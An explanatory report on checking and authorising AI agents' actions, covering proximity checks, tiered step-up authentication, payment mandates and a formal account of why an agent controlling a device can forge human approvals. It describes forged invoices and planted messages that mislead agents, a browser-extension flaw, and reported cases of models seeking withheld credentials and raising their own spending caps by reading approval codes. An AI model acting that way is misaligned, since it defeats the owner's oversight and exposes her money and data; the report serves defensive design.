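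Even with this weakness, timing packets with Channel Sounding would be a large improvement on ordinary Bluetooth, which did not detect NCC Group's relay. Phase-based ranging alone doesn't give the same assurance.

### Comparing what two devices sense

Co-presence detection compares the two devices' surroundings and needs no precise timing. When the phone asks to unlock the laptop, the laptop sends a challenge, and both devices record their surroundings for a few seconds. The phone returns its reply with an encrypted copy of its recording. The laptop checks the reply and compares the two recordings. If the phone is at the office and the laptop is elsewhere, a relay can forward the phone's reply, but the recording will contain the office's noise and Wi-Fi networks.

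Juuti and colleagues report that, in early tests, Halevi and colleagues made no errors when they compared sound. With light, they wrongly accepted 6.5 per cent of separated pairs and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of pairs that were together. But when Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues applied the same sound comparison to another group's recordings in *Contextual Proximity Detection in the Face of Context-Manipulating Adversaries* (2015), they wrongly accepted 9.3 per cent of separated pairs.

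*Perils of Zero-Interaction Security in the Internet of Things* (Fomichev and colleagues, 2019) re-tested five published schemes under more realistic conditions, in cars and offices, using more than 4,250 hours of sound recordings. Error rates ranged from 0.6 to 52.8 per cent, depending on the scheme and the setting; random guessing would give 50 per cent. A low error rate in the room where researchers developed a scheme is therefore weak evidence that it will work elsewhere.

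Such errors could happen without any attacker. For example, phones in different flats may pick up the same football commentary, and two devices in the same room may record different sounds because one is under a cushion.

### Faking the surroundings

Shrestha and colleagues then asked what an attacker could do by influencing the sensors. They assumed the attacker could reach the laptop or car while nobody was watching it, but couldn't take over either device. This covers a stolen laptop or one left at home while the owner is at work.

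The researchers faked sound by using Skype to play the noise around the phone beside the laptop. Over Wi-Fi, this fooled the comparison every time in four of the noise combinations they tried, and 20 per cent of the time in another. Over a mobile connection, its success rate ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. The attack failed when the real noise near the laptop drowned out the copy. The researchers had only about 100 recordings, so the individual percentages are rough.

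Manipulating the other sensors took only household items. A cheap router could imitate the Wi-Fi networks near the phone, with adjustable signal strength. The researchers used a hair dryer to hold a temperature sensor's reading at a chosen level for almost two minutes, and an ice cube to lower another's reading. They raised the humidity with hot coffee. They also sealed a sensor in a plastic bag and pumped out the air, which changed its altitude reading by more than 60 metres.

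To estimate how often such attacks would succeed, Shrestha and colleagues altered existing recordings to imitate the attacks. The table shows how often several systems accepted devices that were apart. Some systems gave all the measurements to one classifier, while others let each sensor, or each group of sensors, vote.

| Sensors and method | Wrongly rejected when together | Wrongly accepted, no faking | Wrongly accepted, worst single fake |
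|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, one classifier | 1.4% | 2.0% | 99.8% (Wi-Fi) |
| Sound, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, each votes | 12.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% (Bluetooth) |
| Temperature, humidity, gas and altitude, one classifier | 3.9% | 7.5% | 55.1% (altitude) |
| Temperature, humidity, gas and altitude, each votes | 14.5% | 13.0% | 33.1% (altitude) |
| All seven, one classifier | 0.0% | 3.0% | 100% (Bluetooth) |
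| All seven, in three groups that vote | 0.0% | 6.9% | 36.9% (sound or Bluetooth) |

Adding sensors didn't make the single classifier safer, because it had learned to rely heavily on the most informative ones, and an attacker needed to fake only one of those. Voting removed this weakness but locked the owner out more often in the two smaller systems. It also failed once an attacker controlled enough votes. With three sensors, faking both sound and Bluetooth raised the rate of wrongful acceptance from 2 to 96 per cent.

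Some combinations of readings are harder to fake. A hair dryer, for example, makes noise and dries the air, which interferes with matching sound or humidity. Shrestha and colleagues expected that a more skilled attacker could do better than they did.

### A phone that checks its own route

The earlier problems arise partly because the laptop decides based on signals that an attacker beside it can influence. In STASH, which recognises an owner's usual routes, the phone decides before it releases any credentials. Juuti and colleagues relied on motion sensors because they considered GPS, radio signals and surrounding conditions too easy to fake.

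The phone turns the last part of a journey into a string of symbols for movement and for left and right turns. It scores how well this string matches a stored route, adding 1 for each match and subtracting 2 for each mismatch and 1 for each gap. Suppose the stored route is "move, move, left, move, right, move", and the phone misses the right turn on a later trip. Five symbols match and one is missing, so the score is 5 − 1 = 4 out of a possible 6. For a two-minute route, the initial threshold was 18.

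With one stored example of a two-minute route, STASH on average wrongly accepted other routes 4.3 per cent of the time and wrongly rejected the right one 3.9 per cent of the time. With five examples, these rates fell to 3.4 and 2.8 per cent.

A relay attack can succeed only if it reaches the phone just after the owner has travelled a route that resembles her way home. If her phone has been lying on a desk at work, STASH does not respond. The rate of wrongful acceptance is therefore not the success rate of a typical relay attack. Juuti and colleagues estimate that the system would use 4 to 7 per cent of the battery over a working day.

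STASH would need changes to work with a laptop that the owner carries around, because the stored routes lead to fixed places. STASH also checks the phone when it arrives, but an assistant might try to pay a bill two hours later. The phone could perhaps use its motion sensors to confirm that it hasn't moved since arriving, but Juuti and colleagues didn't test this.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | What it can show |
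|---|---|---|---|
| UWB ranging | Both devices report their times honestly, and the receiver can tell a faint signal from noise | A UWB chip in each device | The phone is within a certain distance, give or take a successful attack of several metres |
| Channel Sounding with packet timing | The same honesty, and a test that detects altered signals | Recent Bluetooth chips in both devices | The phone is near, although a sophisticated attack might hide about 18 metres |
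| Comparing surroundings | Nobody is influencing the sensors | Ordinary sensors, a few seconds of recording and some privacy | The devices are probably in the same place |
| STASH | The owner arrives by a familiar route at a fixed place | Some battery life, and occasional requests to confirm | The phone has just made a journey that resembles one ending there |

UWB offers the strongest evidence against a distant relay, but only if the laptop treats the phone as absent when a measurement fails. Comparing surroundings is cheaper, but it is a poor way to protect money because an attacker can defeat it with a router or a phone call.

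A phone can also be close to a laptop without being in the same room. If the owner is visiting the flat next door, her phone might be on a shelf a metre from her laptop, on the other side of the wall. A check based only on distance would then let someone else use the laptop, even if the measurement were perfect. Comparing the sound around the two devices would probably catch this. In an open-plan office, however, every desk has much the same noise and Wi-Fi networks, so only distance can show which laptop she is sitting at.

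Security also depends on which device makes the decision. If the laptop measures the distance and then allows or blocks a payment, a program that has taken control of the laptop can skip the check. The phone could instead measure the distance and withhold a key until the laptop was near. But the program could then falsify the laptop's reply time, so the system would need protection against distance fraud as well as relays.

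These methods can show only that the two devices are together, whichever one makes the decision, so they don't restrain an agent while the owner is at her desk.

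## Stronger checks for riskier actions

Tiered authorisation requires stronger evidence for an action the more harm it could do and the harder it would be to undo. Engineers call the extra requirement a step-up, which can be a stronger form of login or a fresh approval. An owner who required a fingerprint for everything her assistant does would soon turn the requirement off.

Whether an action can be undone matters as much as how much harm it could do. A $240 card payment and a $240 bank transfer put the same sum at risk. The owner can dispute the card payment but may never recover the transfer.

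A rough calculation shows how the two combine. Let p be the probability that the owner doesn't want the action, H the loss if she doesn't, r the share of the loss she could recover, and c the cost of interrupting her. Going ahead without asking makes sense if:

p × H × (1 − r) < c

Suppose an interruption costs her 50 cents' worth of time. For an irreversible payment of 240 dollars, the system should skip the question only if p is below 1 in 480. If she could expect to recover 90 per cent of the money, the threshold would rise to 1 in 48. For an unsent draft that would waste a dollar's worth of her time if it were wrong, the threshold is 1 in 2. The formula assumes that she would catch the mistake if asked, but studies of permission prompts give reason to doubt that.

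### Phones that decide when to ask

Phone locks once covered either every app or none. *Progressive Authentication* (Riva, Qin and colleagues, 2012) proposed that a phone estimate how likely it is that its owner is holding it, and ask for a PIN only when that likelihood is too low for the app being opened. The paper's survey suggested that people wanted something in between. According to Threatpost, a security news site, respondents who locked their phones wanted about half their apps to open without a PIN, and those who didn't wanted a lock on about half.

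*Progressive Authentication on Mobile Devices* (Fritchen, 2015), a student's summary of the work, describes three tiers of apps. Public apps, such as a weather forecast, needed no evidence of identity. Private apps needed medium confidence, and confidential apps needed high confidence, which usually meant a PIN.

The design depended on whether the phone had stayed with its owner since she logged in. If she ends a call and puts the phone in her pocket, nobody else has had a chance to take it, so her earlier login is still good evidence that she has it. That evidence weakens if she leaves the phone on a table. The prototype tracked this with motion, light, temperature and humidity sensors, a microphone and Bluetooth. The researchers recorded who was in contact with the phone and trained a classifier to infer that from the sensor readings. The most informative signal was whether another device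 the owner had already logged in to was nearby. Next came how long the phone had been in the same kind of place, the time since the last PIN entry, and the time since the microphone had picked up the owner's voice.

Nine people tried the prototype in a laboratory while others attempted to use their phones, and none of the attackers got in. Participants entered a PIN 11.2 times on average, 42 per cent fewer than the 19.2 times an ordinary lock would have required.

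The average combines very different results from each tier. The system removed every login for public apps, which it could have done without sensors, and none for confidential apps. The sensors therefore reduced logins only for private apps, where the reduction depended on how much risk the researchers allowed.

| Setting for private apps | Asked the owner for a PIN unnecessarily | Overestimated the user's authenticity |
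|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 57.7% | 3.3% |
| Least cautious | 34.4% | 16.1% |

A test with nine users following a script can't show how well the system would perform against a thief over a year. *Implicit Smartphone User Authentication with Sensors and Contextual Machine Learning* (2017) criticises the small sample and notes that some of the sensors require the user's permission. The zero in the confidential tier matters more for the plumber's invoice. A banking app belongs in that tier, so the owner would still have typed her PIN before each payment.

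Hayashi and colleagues also varied the kind of login in *CASA* (2013), short for context-aware scalable authentication. Their system starts with passive factors, which are facts the phone can gather without involving the user, such as its location. It then picks a form of active authentication strong enough to reach a set level of security. An owner might need to do nothing at home but have to type a password in an unfamiliar street. Across three user studies, they found that location worked well as a passive factor and that people could avoid up to 68 per cent of active logins compared with a fixed requirement. The reduction is much larger for somebody who spends most of the day at home than for somebody who travels.

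### Checks that depend on place

iOS and Android now both use location to add checks in unfamiliar places. Apple introduced Stolen Device Protection in January 2024, after a series of thefts in which thieves watched people type their passcodes and then took their phones. With the feature on, an iPhone away from familiar places such as home and work requires Face ID or Touch ID before it fills in saved passwords, and doesn't accept the passcode instead. Changing the passcode or the Apple Account password requires a biometric scan, an hour's wait and a second scan. Users can also choose to apply these rules everywhere.

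Google announced a similar feature for Android, Identity Check, in January 2025, starting with its Pixel phones. Outside places the owner has marked as trusted, the phone requires a biometric scan to change its PIN, turn off theft protection or use saved passwords.

These features suit the attacker they were designed for, a stranger who knows the passcode and has taken the phone away. By default, the extra checks don't apply in familiar places such as the owner's home, so they don't apply there to a housemate who knows the passcode or to an AI assistant running on the phone.

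Unlike the location check, the hour's wait gives the owner time to notice the theft and mark the phone as lost. A bank could similarly tell the owner about a first payment to a new account and hold it for an hour. That would help even if a forged invoice had misled her assistant, provided she read the message and recognised that something was wrong.

### Step-up between an app and a bank

Online services need a common way to ask for stronger evidence. RFC 9470, published in 2023, provides one for apps that reach a user's account through OAuth. Suppose the assistant's app already holds an access token, the credential that a bank checks on each request, and now asks to make a payment:

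1. The bank's server finds that the login behind the token was too weak or too long ago. It refuses the request with the error "insufficient_user_authentication", and states the kind of login it wants, the maximum age of that login, or both.
2. The app sends the owner to the bank's login server with these requirements.
3. She logs in again, for example with a passkey.
4. The app receives a new token that records how and when she logged in, and repeats the request.

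A bank can use this to accept a morning login for reading a balance but require a login within the last five minutes for a transfer. The new token doesn't record which transfer she logged in to make. If its scope covers payments in general, the assistant could use it to pay the forged invoice as easily as the genuine one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a draft submitted to the group that maintains OAuth, distinguish two things a bank might want to know. Grant-layer authority is what the agent may do in general, such as book a picnic spot. Execution-layer evidence is proof that the user agreed to a particular booking, with its place, price and date. They find that OAuth has no standard way to produce or check this evidence. OAuth also works between services on a network and wasn't built to manage permissions inside an operating system,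 so this kind of step-up can protect the owner's bank account but not a folder on her laptop.

### Combining the signals

A system with several weak signals needs a rule for adding them up. Bayes' rule, which gives the odds of danger after an approval, can also combine several signals. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of signal 1 × likelihood ratio of signal 2 × …

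The prior odds are the odds the system assigns to the claim before it checks the signals. A signal's likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears when the claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false.

Suppose someone is using the owner's laptop, and past experience puts the odds that it is the owner at 9 to 1. Her phone is near the laptop 95 per cent of the time when she is using it and 5 per cent of the time when somebody else is, so a nearby phone has a ratio of 95 ÷ 5 = 19. The laptop is in a familiar place 90 per cent of the time when she uses it and 30 per cent of the time when others do, which gives a ratio of 3. These numbers are invented for illustration. If both signals are present, the odds become:

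9 × 19 × 3 = 513 to 1

The probability that someone else is at the keyboard is then 1 in 514, just under the limit of 1 in 480 for an irreversible $240 payment.

A missing signal also changes the odds. If her phone isn't nearby, the ratio is 5 ÷ 95, or 1/19, and the odds in the same familiar place fall to about 1.4 to 1. A system should then ask for a PIN before doing almost anything.

A relay attacker can make the phone seem near whenever they like. The signal is then about as likely with an attacker as with the owner, so its ratio drops to 1 and the odds are only 9 × 3 = 27 to 1, far too low for the payment. Relays weaken the signal even if few intruders have them. If one in ten did, intruders as a whole would show a nearby phone 14.5 per cent of the time, the ratio would fall from 19 to about 6.6, and the final odds would be about 177 to 1.

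Multiplying ratios is correct only if the signals are independent once we know who is at the laptop. CASA used a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes this independence, but the assumption often fails. A housemate who borrows the laptop while the owner is in the next room triggers both signals, because being at home also brings the phone near. The second ratio should be measured among cases where the phone is nearby. If place adds no information in those cases, its ratio is 1 and the odds are 171 to 1.

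### Why context can't check the agent

So far, the calculation has considered whether the user is the owner or an intruder. With an agent, the system also has to judge whether the owner wants a payment, and the payments she wants come from the same program on the same laptop as those she doesn't.

Suppose she would want nine out of ten of the payments that the assistant proposes. Her phone is beside the laptop 95 per cent of the time when the assistant pays a genuine invoice, and also 95 per cent of the time when it pays a forged one, because the forger doesn't influence where she sits. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 95 = 1, so detecting the phone nearby leaves the probability that she would want the payment at nine in ten. The same applies to the familiar place, the Wi-Fi network, the fingerprint she used to unlock the laptop and the way she types.

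| | Intruder | Intruder with a relay | Assistant misled by an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in question | The owner is at the laptop | The owner is at the laptop | The owner wants this payment |
| Prior odds | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Ratio for a nearby phone | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio for a familiar place | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Final odds | 513 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

More sensors wouldn't change the last column, because each one would multiply the odds by 1. The odds would stay at 9 to 1, and one payment in ten would still be wrong. The ratios could differ slightly from 1 if harmful actions happened at unusual times, for instance if an attacker's messages arrived at night and the assistant acted on them immediately. An attacker can avoid this by sending invoices during the day.

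Only evidence about the action itself can raise these odds. Suppose the account number matches the one the owner has saved for the plumber in 90 per cent of the payments she wants, but in only 1 per cent of those she doesn't. A match is then 90 times as likely if she wants the payment, so it raises the odds that she does from 9:1 to 810:1 without any sensor.

Her approval is also a signal of this kind, and its ratio depends on how carefully she reads. The results for people who approved each action in Yan's study give a ratio of about 2.3, which would raise odds of 9 to 1 only to about 21 to 1. For a saved payee, matching the account number against a reliable record therefore raises the odds more than a typical approval does.

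### Authority while the user is away

Some tasks have to run when the owner isn't there to approve them. She can authorise them in advance by signing a mandate, provided that the system verified her when she signed it and that something other than the agent enforces its limits.

Asking the user for permission later isn't always safer. Chen and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. On Tuesday afternoon, the assistant finds a park and requests two permissions, parks.book and calendar.write. By then she may have forgotten her request, and the prompt looks much like a phishing attempt. She may want to know which park it is or whether there is a fee, but she can only allow or refuse the permissions.

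One proposal is to keep the limits a user has already approved attached to the task, so that the service can check the final action against them. The user should also be able to cancel a task, such as planning a picnic, together with every permission granted for it. OAuth's standard for cancelling access works on one token at a time, so an app would have to keep its own list of which tokens belong to which task.

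Unlike a fresh approval, a mandate also can't reflect what happens after she signs it. If she allows a payment to the plumber on Monday evening and a pipe bursts again that night, the mandate is still valid on Tuesday morning, even if she no longer wants to pay. A short expiry and a way to cancel the mandate from her phone both limit this risk.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, is a detailed design for issuing and checking mandates. It mainly covers coding agents, which often use keys that any program in the same session can copy. The authenticator is a separate program that holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs requests for it, so the model never receives a key.

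If a bank supported the design, paying the plumber would involve these steps:

1. The authenticator creates a pair of keys for use with this bank only. It gives the bank an attestation, signed evidence from the hardware about where the private key was made and how it is protected.
2. It shows the owner a draft mandate in plain language, on the laptop or her phone, and she signs it with her passkey. The bank records the agent's public key as a separate credential on her account, which it can cancel without affecting her own login.
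3. When the agent wants to pay, the authenticator checks that the mandate allows the action and hasn't expired.
4. If the mandate lists payments as needing fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to her phone. Her approval covers that one action, and nobody can reuse it for another.
5. The bank makes its own checks, including the mandate, the signatures and a counter that must rise with each request. A counter that fails to rise suggests that someone has copied the key, so the bank cancels the credential. Otherwise, it issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

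The software that runs the agent, called the runtime, gives the authenticator the address of the site the agent is connected to. The model can't choose this address. If hostile text sends the agent to an imitation of the bank's site, the authenticator has no key for that address, and a signature made for one site is useless at another. Passkeys protect people from phishing in the same way.

Services can also take into account how well the keys are protected. The design reduces the many kinds of hardware evidence to four assurance levels:

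| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Keys in ordinary software |
| AL1 | Keys in the system's key store without hardware isolation, or a cloud identity alone |
| AL2 | Keys in dedicated secure hardware, such as the Secure Enclave in a Mac, with the rest of the computer's software not isolated |
| AL3 | Keys in protected hardware that also isolates the agent's code and has checked which code is running |

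For example, a service could require AL2 and a human approval to publish software. An ordinary laptop would typically reach AL2, and a suitable cloud server AL3. These tiers measure the risk that someone steals or misuses the key, so a higher level doesn't make an agent less likely to treat a forged invoice as genuine.

An agent can pass work to another agent, but the mandate it passes on can't cover services or actions that its own mandate doesn't, expire later, or require a lower assurance level. If the assistant passes the payment to a bill-paying agent, that agent can't gain access to the owner's mail or keep its authority after the original mandate expires.

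The authenticator also signs a record of every request it grants or refuses. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting an entry leaves a gap that an investigator can detect. The owner could see from this record which agent used her bank account and under which mandate, but not which files it read, since opening a local file doesn't require a signature.

Ganesan judged from written reports that the design would have blocked three of five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and contained the other two. Nobody has yet built the system in full, and he acknowledges that its prompts could lead to approval fatigue.

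The design is also vulnerable on the owner's own device. Hardware can stop a program from copying a key, but most desktop systems can't prove to the authenticator which program is requesting a signature. The design checks whether it launched the program itself, but malicious software with administrator rights could defeat that check. The owner's phone provides a second barrier only when a payment needs fresh approval, which the mandate doesn't require for every payment.

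### Payment mandates for present and absent buyers

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies mandates to shopping. Version 0.1 supported purchases with the buyer present. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, reports on its website that v0.2 added "Human Not Present" payments. Google has since donated the protocol to the alliance, which announced the donation on 28 April along with two working groups on agents and payments (PPC Land, 2026). In August 2026, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described v0.2.

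AP2 uses one mandate for what the buyer is purchasing and another for the payment. Each can be open, stating conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one finished order. The seller and the payment companies always receive closed mandates, but who signs them depends on whether the buyer is present.

| | Human present | Human not present |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | The finished order and its payment | Conditions, such as a maximum price |
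| Who signs the closed mandates | The buyer | The agent, with a key that the buyer's open mandates name |
| What the recipients verify | The buyer's signature and the order | Both signatures, and whether the order meets the conditions |

In one of the protocol's examples, a buyer wants her agent to buy two concert tickets near the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks she wants, and she confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The agent can then buy the tickets while she is asleep. If the seller isn't sure its offer matches her conditions, it can require her to come back and confirm.

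AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires a Trusted Surface, a screen that must not depend on a language model, to obtain the buyer's consent, and it requires ordinary code to check every condition. The open mandates, which give the agent permission to spend, should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may not use them for a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Otherwise, an agent allowed to spend 240 dollars could spend that amount at each of several shops.

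The rule as written is addressed to the agent it is meant to restrain. It can hold against a compromised agent only if someone else records which mandates have already been used for a purchase. The company that supplies the payment credential is well placed to do this because every purchase has to pass through it.

AP2 also lets an approved agent provider sign in place of the buyer. A shop that accepts this signature is trusting the provider's account of what the buyer agreed to, which is weaker evidence than a signature from the buyer's own device. The company that makes the agent may also supply the Trusted Surface in the same app.

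In both AP2 and the Agent Authenticator, an absent user's authority comes from limits she signed earlier. AP2's conditions describe a purchase in detail but apply only to commerce, while Ganesan's mandates can cover any online service and always trace back to a named person's passkey.

Neither fits the plumber's case especially well yet. According to AP2's documentation, the initial version supports cards and similar payments, with bank transfers to follow, and a seller must sign the order before the agent can pay. A plumber who emails a PDF with an account number doesn't sign the order. If he used an invoicing service that did, the owner would gain some protection, because a forger who edited the PDF couldn't produce the service's signature. A forger with an account at the same service could produce one, so the owner's mandate would still have to name the plumber as the payee.

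### Three tiers for the invoice

The owner could combine these ideas as follows when she asks the assistant to pay the plumber's invoice:

| Tier | What the assistant does | What could go wrong | Evidence required | If she is away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opens the plumber's message and the attached invoice | Private details reach the model, and nobody can take them back | Her request, and a login on this device today | Allowed for this message only |
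| Drafting | Fills in the payment form and writes a reply without sending it | She has to correct or delete the draft | The same | Allowed |
| Paying | Sends 240 dollars | She may not get the money back | A fresh fingerprint and her approval of the payee and amount | Allowed only to the plumber's saved account, under a signed mandate for one payment of up to 240 dollars |

She would be interrupted once if she were at home and not at all if she had signed a mandate, which seems reasonable for one bill. If the account number were new, she would still have to call the plumber first.

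Reading is in the lowest tier only because the agent is limited to one message from a plumber. Reading her tax returns or medical letters belongs in a higher tier. If the model runs in the cloud, opening such a file sends its contents to another company, and unlike a mistaken draft, that can't be undone.

Drafting can also be riskier than it looks, because some mail programs copy drafts to a server and some web forms save what the user types before she presses "Send". The bank or app developer has to identify the step at which an action takes effect, or the tiered checks will come at the wrong point.

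### When harmless steps add up

The most serious objection to tiers is that they apply to each action separately, while harm can come from several actions together. If the assistant may make any payment of up to 50 dollars without asking, five payments of 48 dollars would cost the owner as much as the plumber's invoice, and the assistant would never have to ask.

One of the incidents Ganesan describes shows the same problem with information. In 2025, a hostile message in a public code repository led an agent to read private repositories and make their contents public. Coding agents routinely read private code and publish proposed changes, and the damage came from doing one after the other.

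A cumulative limit works well for money. The system adds each new payment to those the assistant has already made. If the total would exceed a budget B, it asks the owner first. The assistant then can't spend more than B before the owner hears about it, even if an attacker splits a large payment into smaller ones. In AP2, an open payment mandate can include a budget as one of its conditions.

How much a weekly budget protects her depends on when it refills. If a 100-dollar budget resets at midnight on Sunday, an attacker could spend 100 dollars just before midnight and another 100 just after. Checking each payment against the total spent over the last seven days prevents this, but a patient attacker could still take 100 dollars a week, or 5,200 dollars a year. The budget could instead refill only after she has looked through a list of what the assistant spent. That still relies on her attention,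 but a weekly list lets her see patterns across payments, which separate prompts don't.

Two agents also mustn't be able to spend the same budget. Under Ganesan's rule, a mandate can only narrow, but each helper's mandate is compared only with the original. If the assistant passes a 240-dollar limit to two helpers, each has no more authority than the assistant had, yet together they could spend 480 dollars. The limit has to be divided between them, or the bank has to keep one running total for all of them. Either way, the bank or a device such as her phone should keep count, since an agent that keeps its own count can miscount.

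Cumulative limits work less well for information, because a single tax return is enough for identity theft and no useful limit would be low enough to prevent that. A cap on volume does still slow bulk copying. Chen and colleagues give the example of a research assistant that may download no more than 100 papers an hour. They point out that OAuth's ordinary scopes can't express such a cap, so each service has to build its own.

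Protecting information requires rules about combinations of actions. For example, once the assistant has opened a private document, sending anything outside the device could require approval until the task ends. This rule would have stopped the agent in the repository incident, but it would also interrupt many ordinary errands, such as sending a signed form back to the accountant. The tests of CSAgent on Slack tasks showed how disruptive such interruptions can be.

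A third kind of sequence changes the information that later checks depend on. Suppose the assistant reads a forged notice of new bank details and updates the account number saved under the plumber's name. The edit moves no money and takes seconds to reverse, so a simple scheme would put it in the drafting tier. The next day, the assistant pays the plumber's saved account, as the mandate allows. The amount is correct and within budget, but the money goes to the forger.

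Stolen Device Protection deals with a similar problem by reserving its one-hour delay for changes, such as a new passcode, that would help a thief pass later checks. A bank could likewise treat an edit to a saved payee like a payment. It could require the owner's fingerprint for the edit, cancel any mandate that relied on the old account number, and hold the first payment to the new account for a day. A plumber who really had changed banks would be paid a day late, but the owner would have time to call him to check.

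## Tying an approval to the action the user saw

Many of the safeguards for the plumber's invoice end with the owner approving something, such as a payment or a new account number. The bank can't watch her do this. It receives only a "yes" and has to work out whether a person gave that answer and whether she was looking at this payment when she did.

This can go wrong in two ways. A program can imitate her input, for instance by clicking "Approve" itself, so that the bank receives an approval nobody gave. Or the screen can show her 240 dollars to the plumber when the request is actually for 2,400 dollars to someone else, so that she clicks "Approve" herself but approves a payment she wasn't shown.

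### Clicks that nobody made

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser, had a flaw of the first kind. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the extension started certain tasks when it detected a click on Anthropic's website, without checking the browser's flag for whether a person or a script had clicked. Another extension that could run scripts on that site could therefore start any of nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document.

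Anthropic restricted other extensions to the list of nine tasks after the security company LayerX found in April that they could give Claude any instruction. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' complaint that the same extensions could still send Claude requests, although the range of requests had changed.

Under the default settings, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Users who had turned on "Act without asking" saw no prompt.

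Manifold Security, the company that found the flaw, reported it to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report from LayerX. It said that earlier report was still open. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found that it still didn't check the mark. Anthropic had not responded publicly by 14 July.

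Manifold also found that a setting in an internal web address could start the extension in its no-prompt mode. Anthropic classed this as informational because only the extension could create that address, and only for tasks the user had told it to run unattended. The Hacker News agreed that outsiders had no direct way to exploit the setting, but warned that a future bug could give them one.

Checking the browser's mark would take one line of code and would stop scripts in a web page. It wouldn't stop a program that operates the mouse through the operating system, because the browser receives those clicks in the same form as the owner's. An agent that can run commands might not need the mouse. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) point out in *I-HITL* that such an agent could start a separate program in advance to send approvals while the agent is paused waiting for one.

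### The trusted path

The traditional remedy is a trusted path, a channel between the user and a trusted part of the system that other programs can't imitate or alter. In Windows, for example, ordinary programs can't intercept Ctrl+Alt+Delete, so a user who presses it can be confident that the next screen comes from Windows.

An approval needs a trusted display, which is a screen that the agent can't imitate or draw over, and a trusted input, which is a button or sensor that it can't operate. Smart card researchers ran into the lack of a trusted display in the 1990s. A card can sign a payment securely, but its holder sees only what the terminal shows, which may not match what the card signs. Engineers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign".

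Breckenridge and colleagues formalized these ideas for AI agents. Their paper's title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", a human approval step that the agent can't remove.

### Two properties of an approval

The paper's model has three parties: the user, a service such as a bank, and a platform such as the user's laptop. The user and the bank can communicate only through the laptop, and the agent controls the laptop completely. The bank is honest and does exactly what the user approved.

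A protocol begins with enrolment, when the bank obtains the data it will later use to check approvals. To approve a message m, such as "pay 240 dollars to this account", the parties carry out a set procedure that gives the bank a proof. The bank then checks the proof against m. The researchers want this to have two properties:

- Completeness: if everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the user approves m, the bank obtains a proof of m that passes its check.
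- Approval-binding: whatever the agent does, if a proof of m passes the check, the user was shown m and approved it.

A bank could easily satisfy completeness alone by accepting every payment, or approval-binding alone by rejecting every payment.

Approval-binding is stricter than OAuth's step-up logins, whose tokens aren't tied to a particular payment. With approval-binding, each proof is valid for only one message.

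### Why the laptop alone can't provide both

Suppose a protocol satisfies completeness and everything between the user and the bank passes through the laptop. The agent can then do the following:

1. It runs a program on the laptop that follows the user's part of the protocol.
2. It gives this imitation user every message that should have gone to the real one.
3. When the request to approve m arrives, it has the imitation user answer yes.
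4. It sends the answers on to the bank.

The bank receives exactly the messages it would have received if the real user had approved m. By completeness, it has to accept them. But the real user never saw the request, so the protocol doesn't satisfy approval-binding.

A better protocol wouldn't help, because the argument holds whatever the messages contain. It would hold even if the user could do cryptography in her head, since the agent could do the same calculations.

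A password doesn't defeat the argument, because in the model the user starts with no secret that the imitation lacks. If she chose the password on the laptop, the agent saw it. If she got it at a branch of the bank, the theorem no longer applies, because the branch is a trusted party outside the laptop. Even then, the agent would learn the password as soon as she typed it, and could use it for a different payment.

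The assumption that the agent controls the whole laptop is pessimistic, since Breckenridge and colleagues accept that sandboxes and permission rules often work. They justify it partly with Anthropic's account of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which ran commands through a tool meant for editing files and searched for credentials that Anthropic had withheld. An agent also may not need to break in, because users often give it access to the channel that carries approvals. In the researchers' experiment with a cryptocurrency wallet, nine of ten models raised their own spending cap at least once by reading the approval code in the user's email.

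### What a separate device has to provide

The way out is a trusted device that the agent doesn't control. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that having one is necessary but not sufficient. The device must also have a suitable connection on each side:

| Connection | One way to satisfy it | The other way |
|---|---|---|
| Between the user and the device | The user can send the device an answer that the agent can't forge | The device can show the user something that the agent can't read |
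| Between the device and the service | The device can send the service a message that the agent can't forge | The service can send the device something that the agent can't read |

A protocol with both properties exists if and only if the device satisfies at least one option in each row. If the device satisfies neither option in the top row, the agent can pose as the user to the device. If it satisfies neither in the bottom row, the agent can pose as the device to the bank.

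A keypad on the device could let the user approve a payment in a way the agent can't forge. She types the amount and the account number, and the device signs exactly what she typed. A button is more convenient, but pressing it only means "yes", so the device also needs a trusted display to show what she is agreeing to.

With a private screen, the device shows her the payment and a fresh code, which she types into the laptop. The device signs the payment only if the code and the payment match its own record. If the agent shows her a fake request with a made-up code, the code won't match the record, so the device won't sign. The proof assumes that nobody can guess a code. A six-digit code would give the agent a one-in-a-million chance per try, so a real device would have to limit tries.

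The device usually creates a key pair and sends the public key to the bank, which checks every approval against it. But the agent could create its own key pair and enrol it in the owner's name, so the device needs attestation to show that the key is its own.

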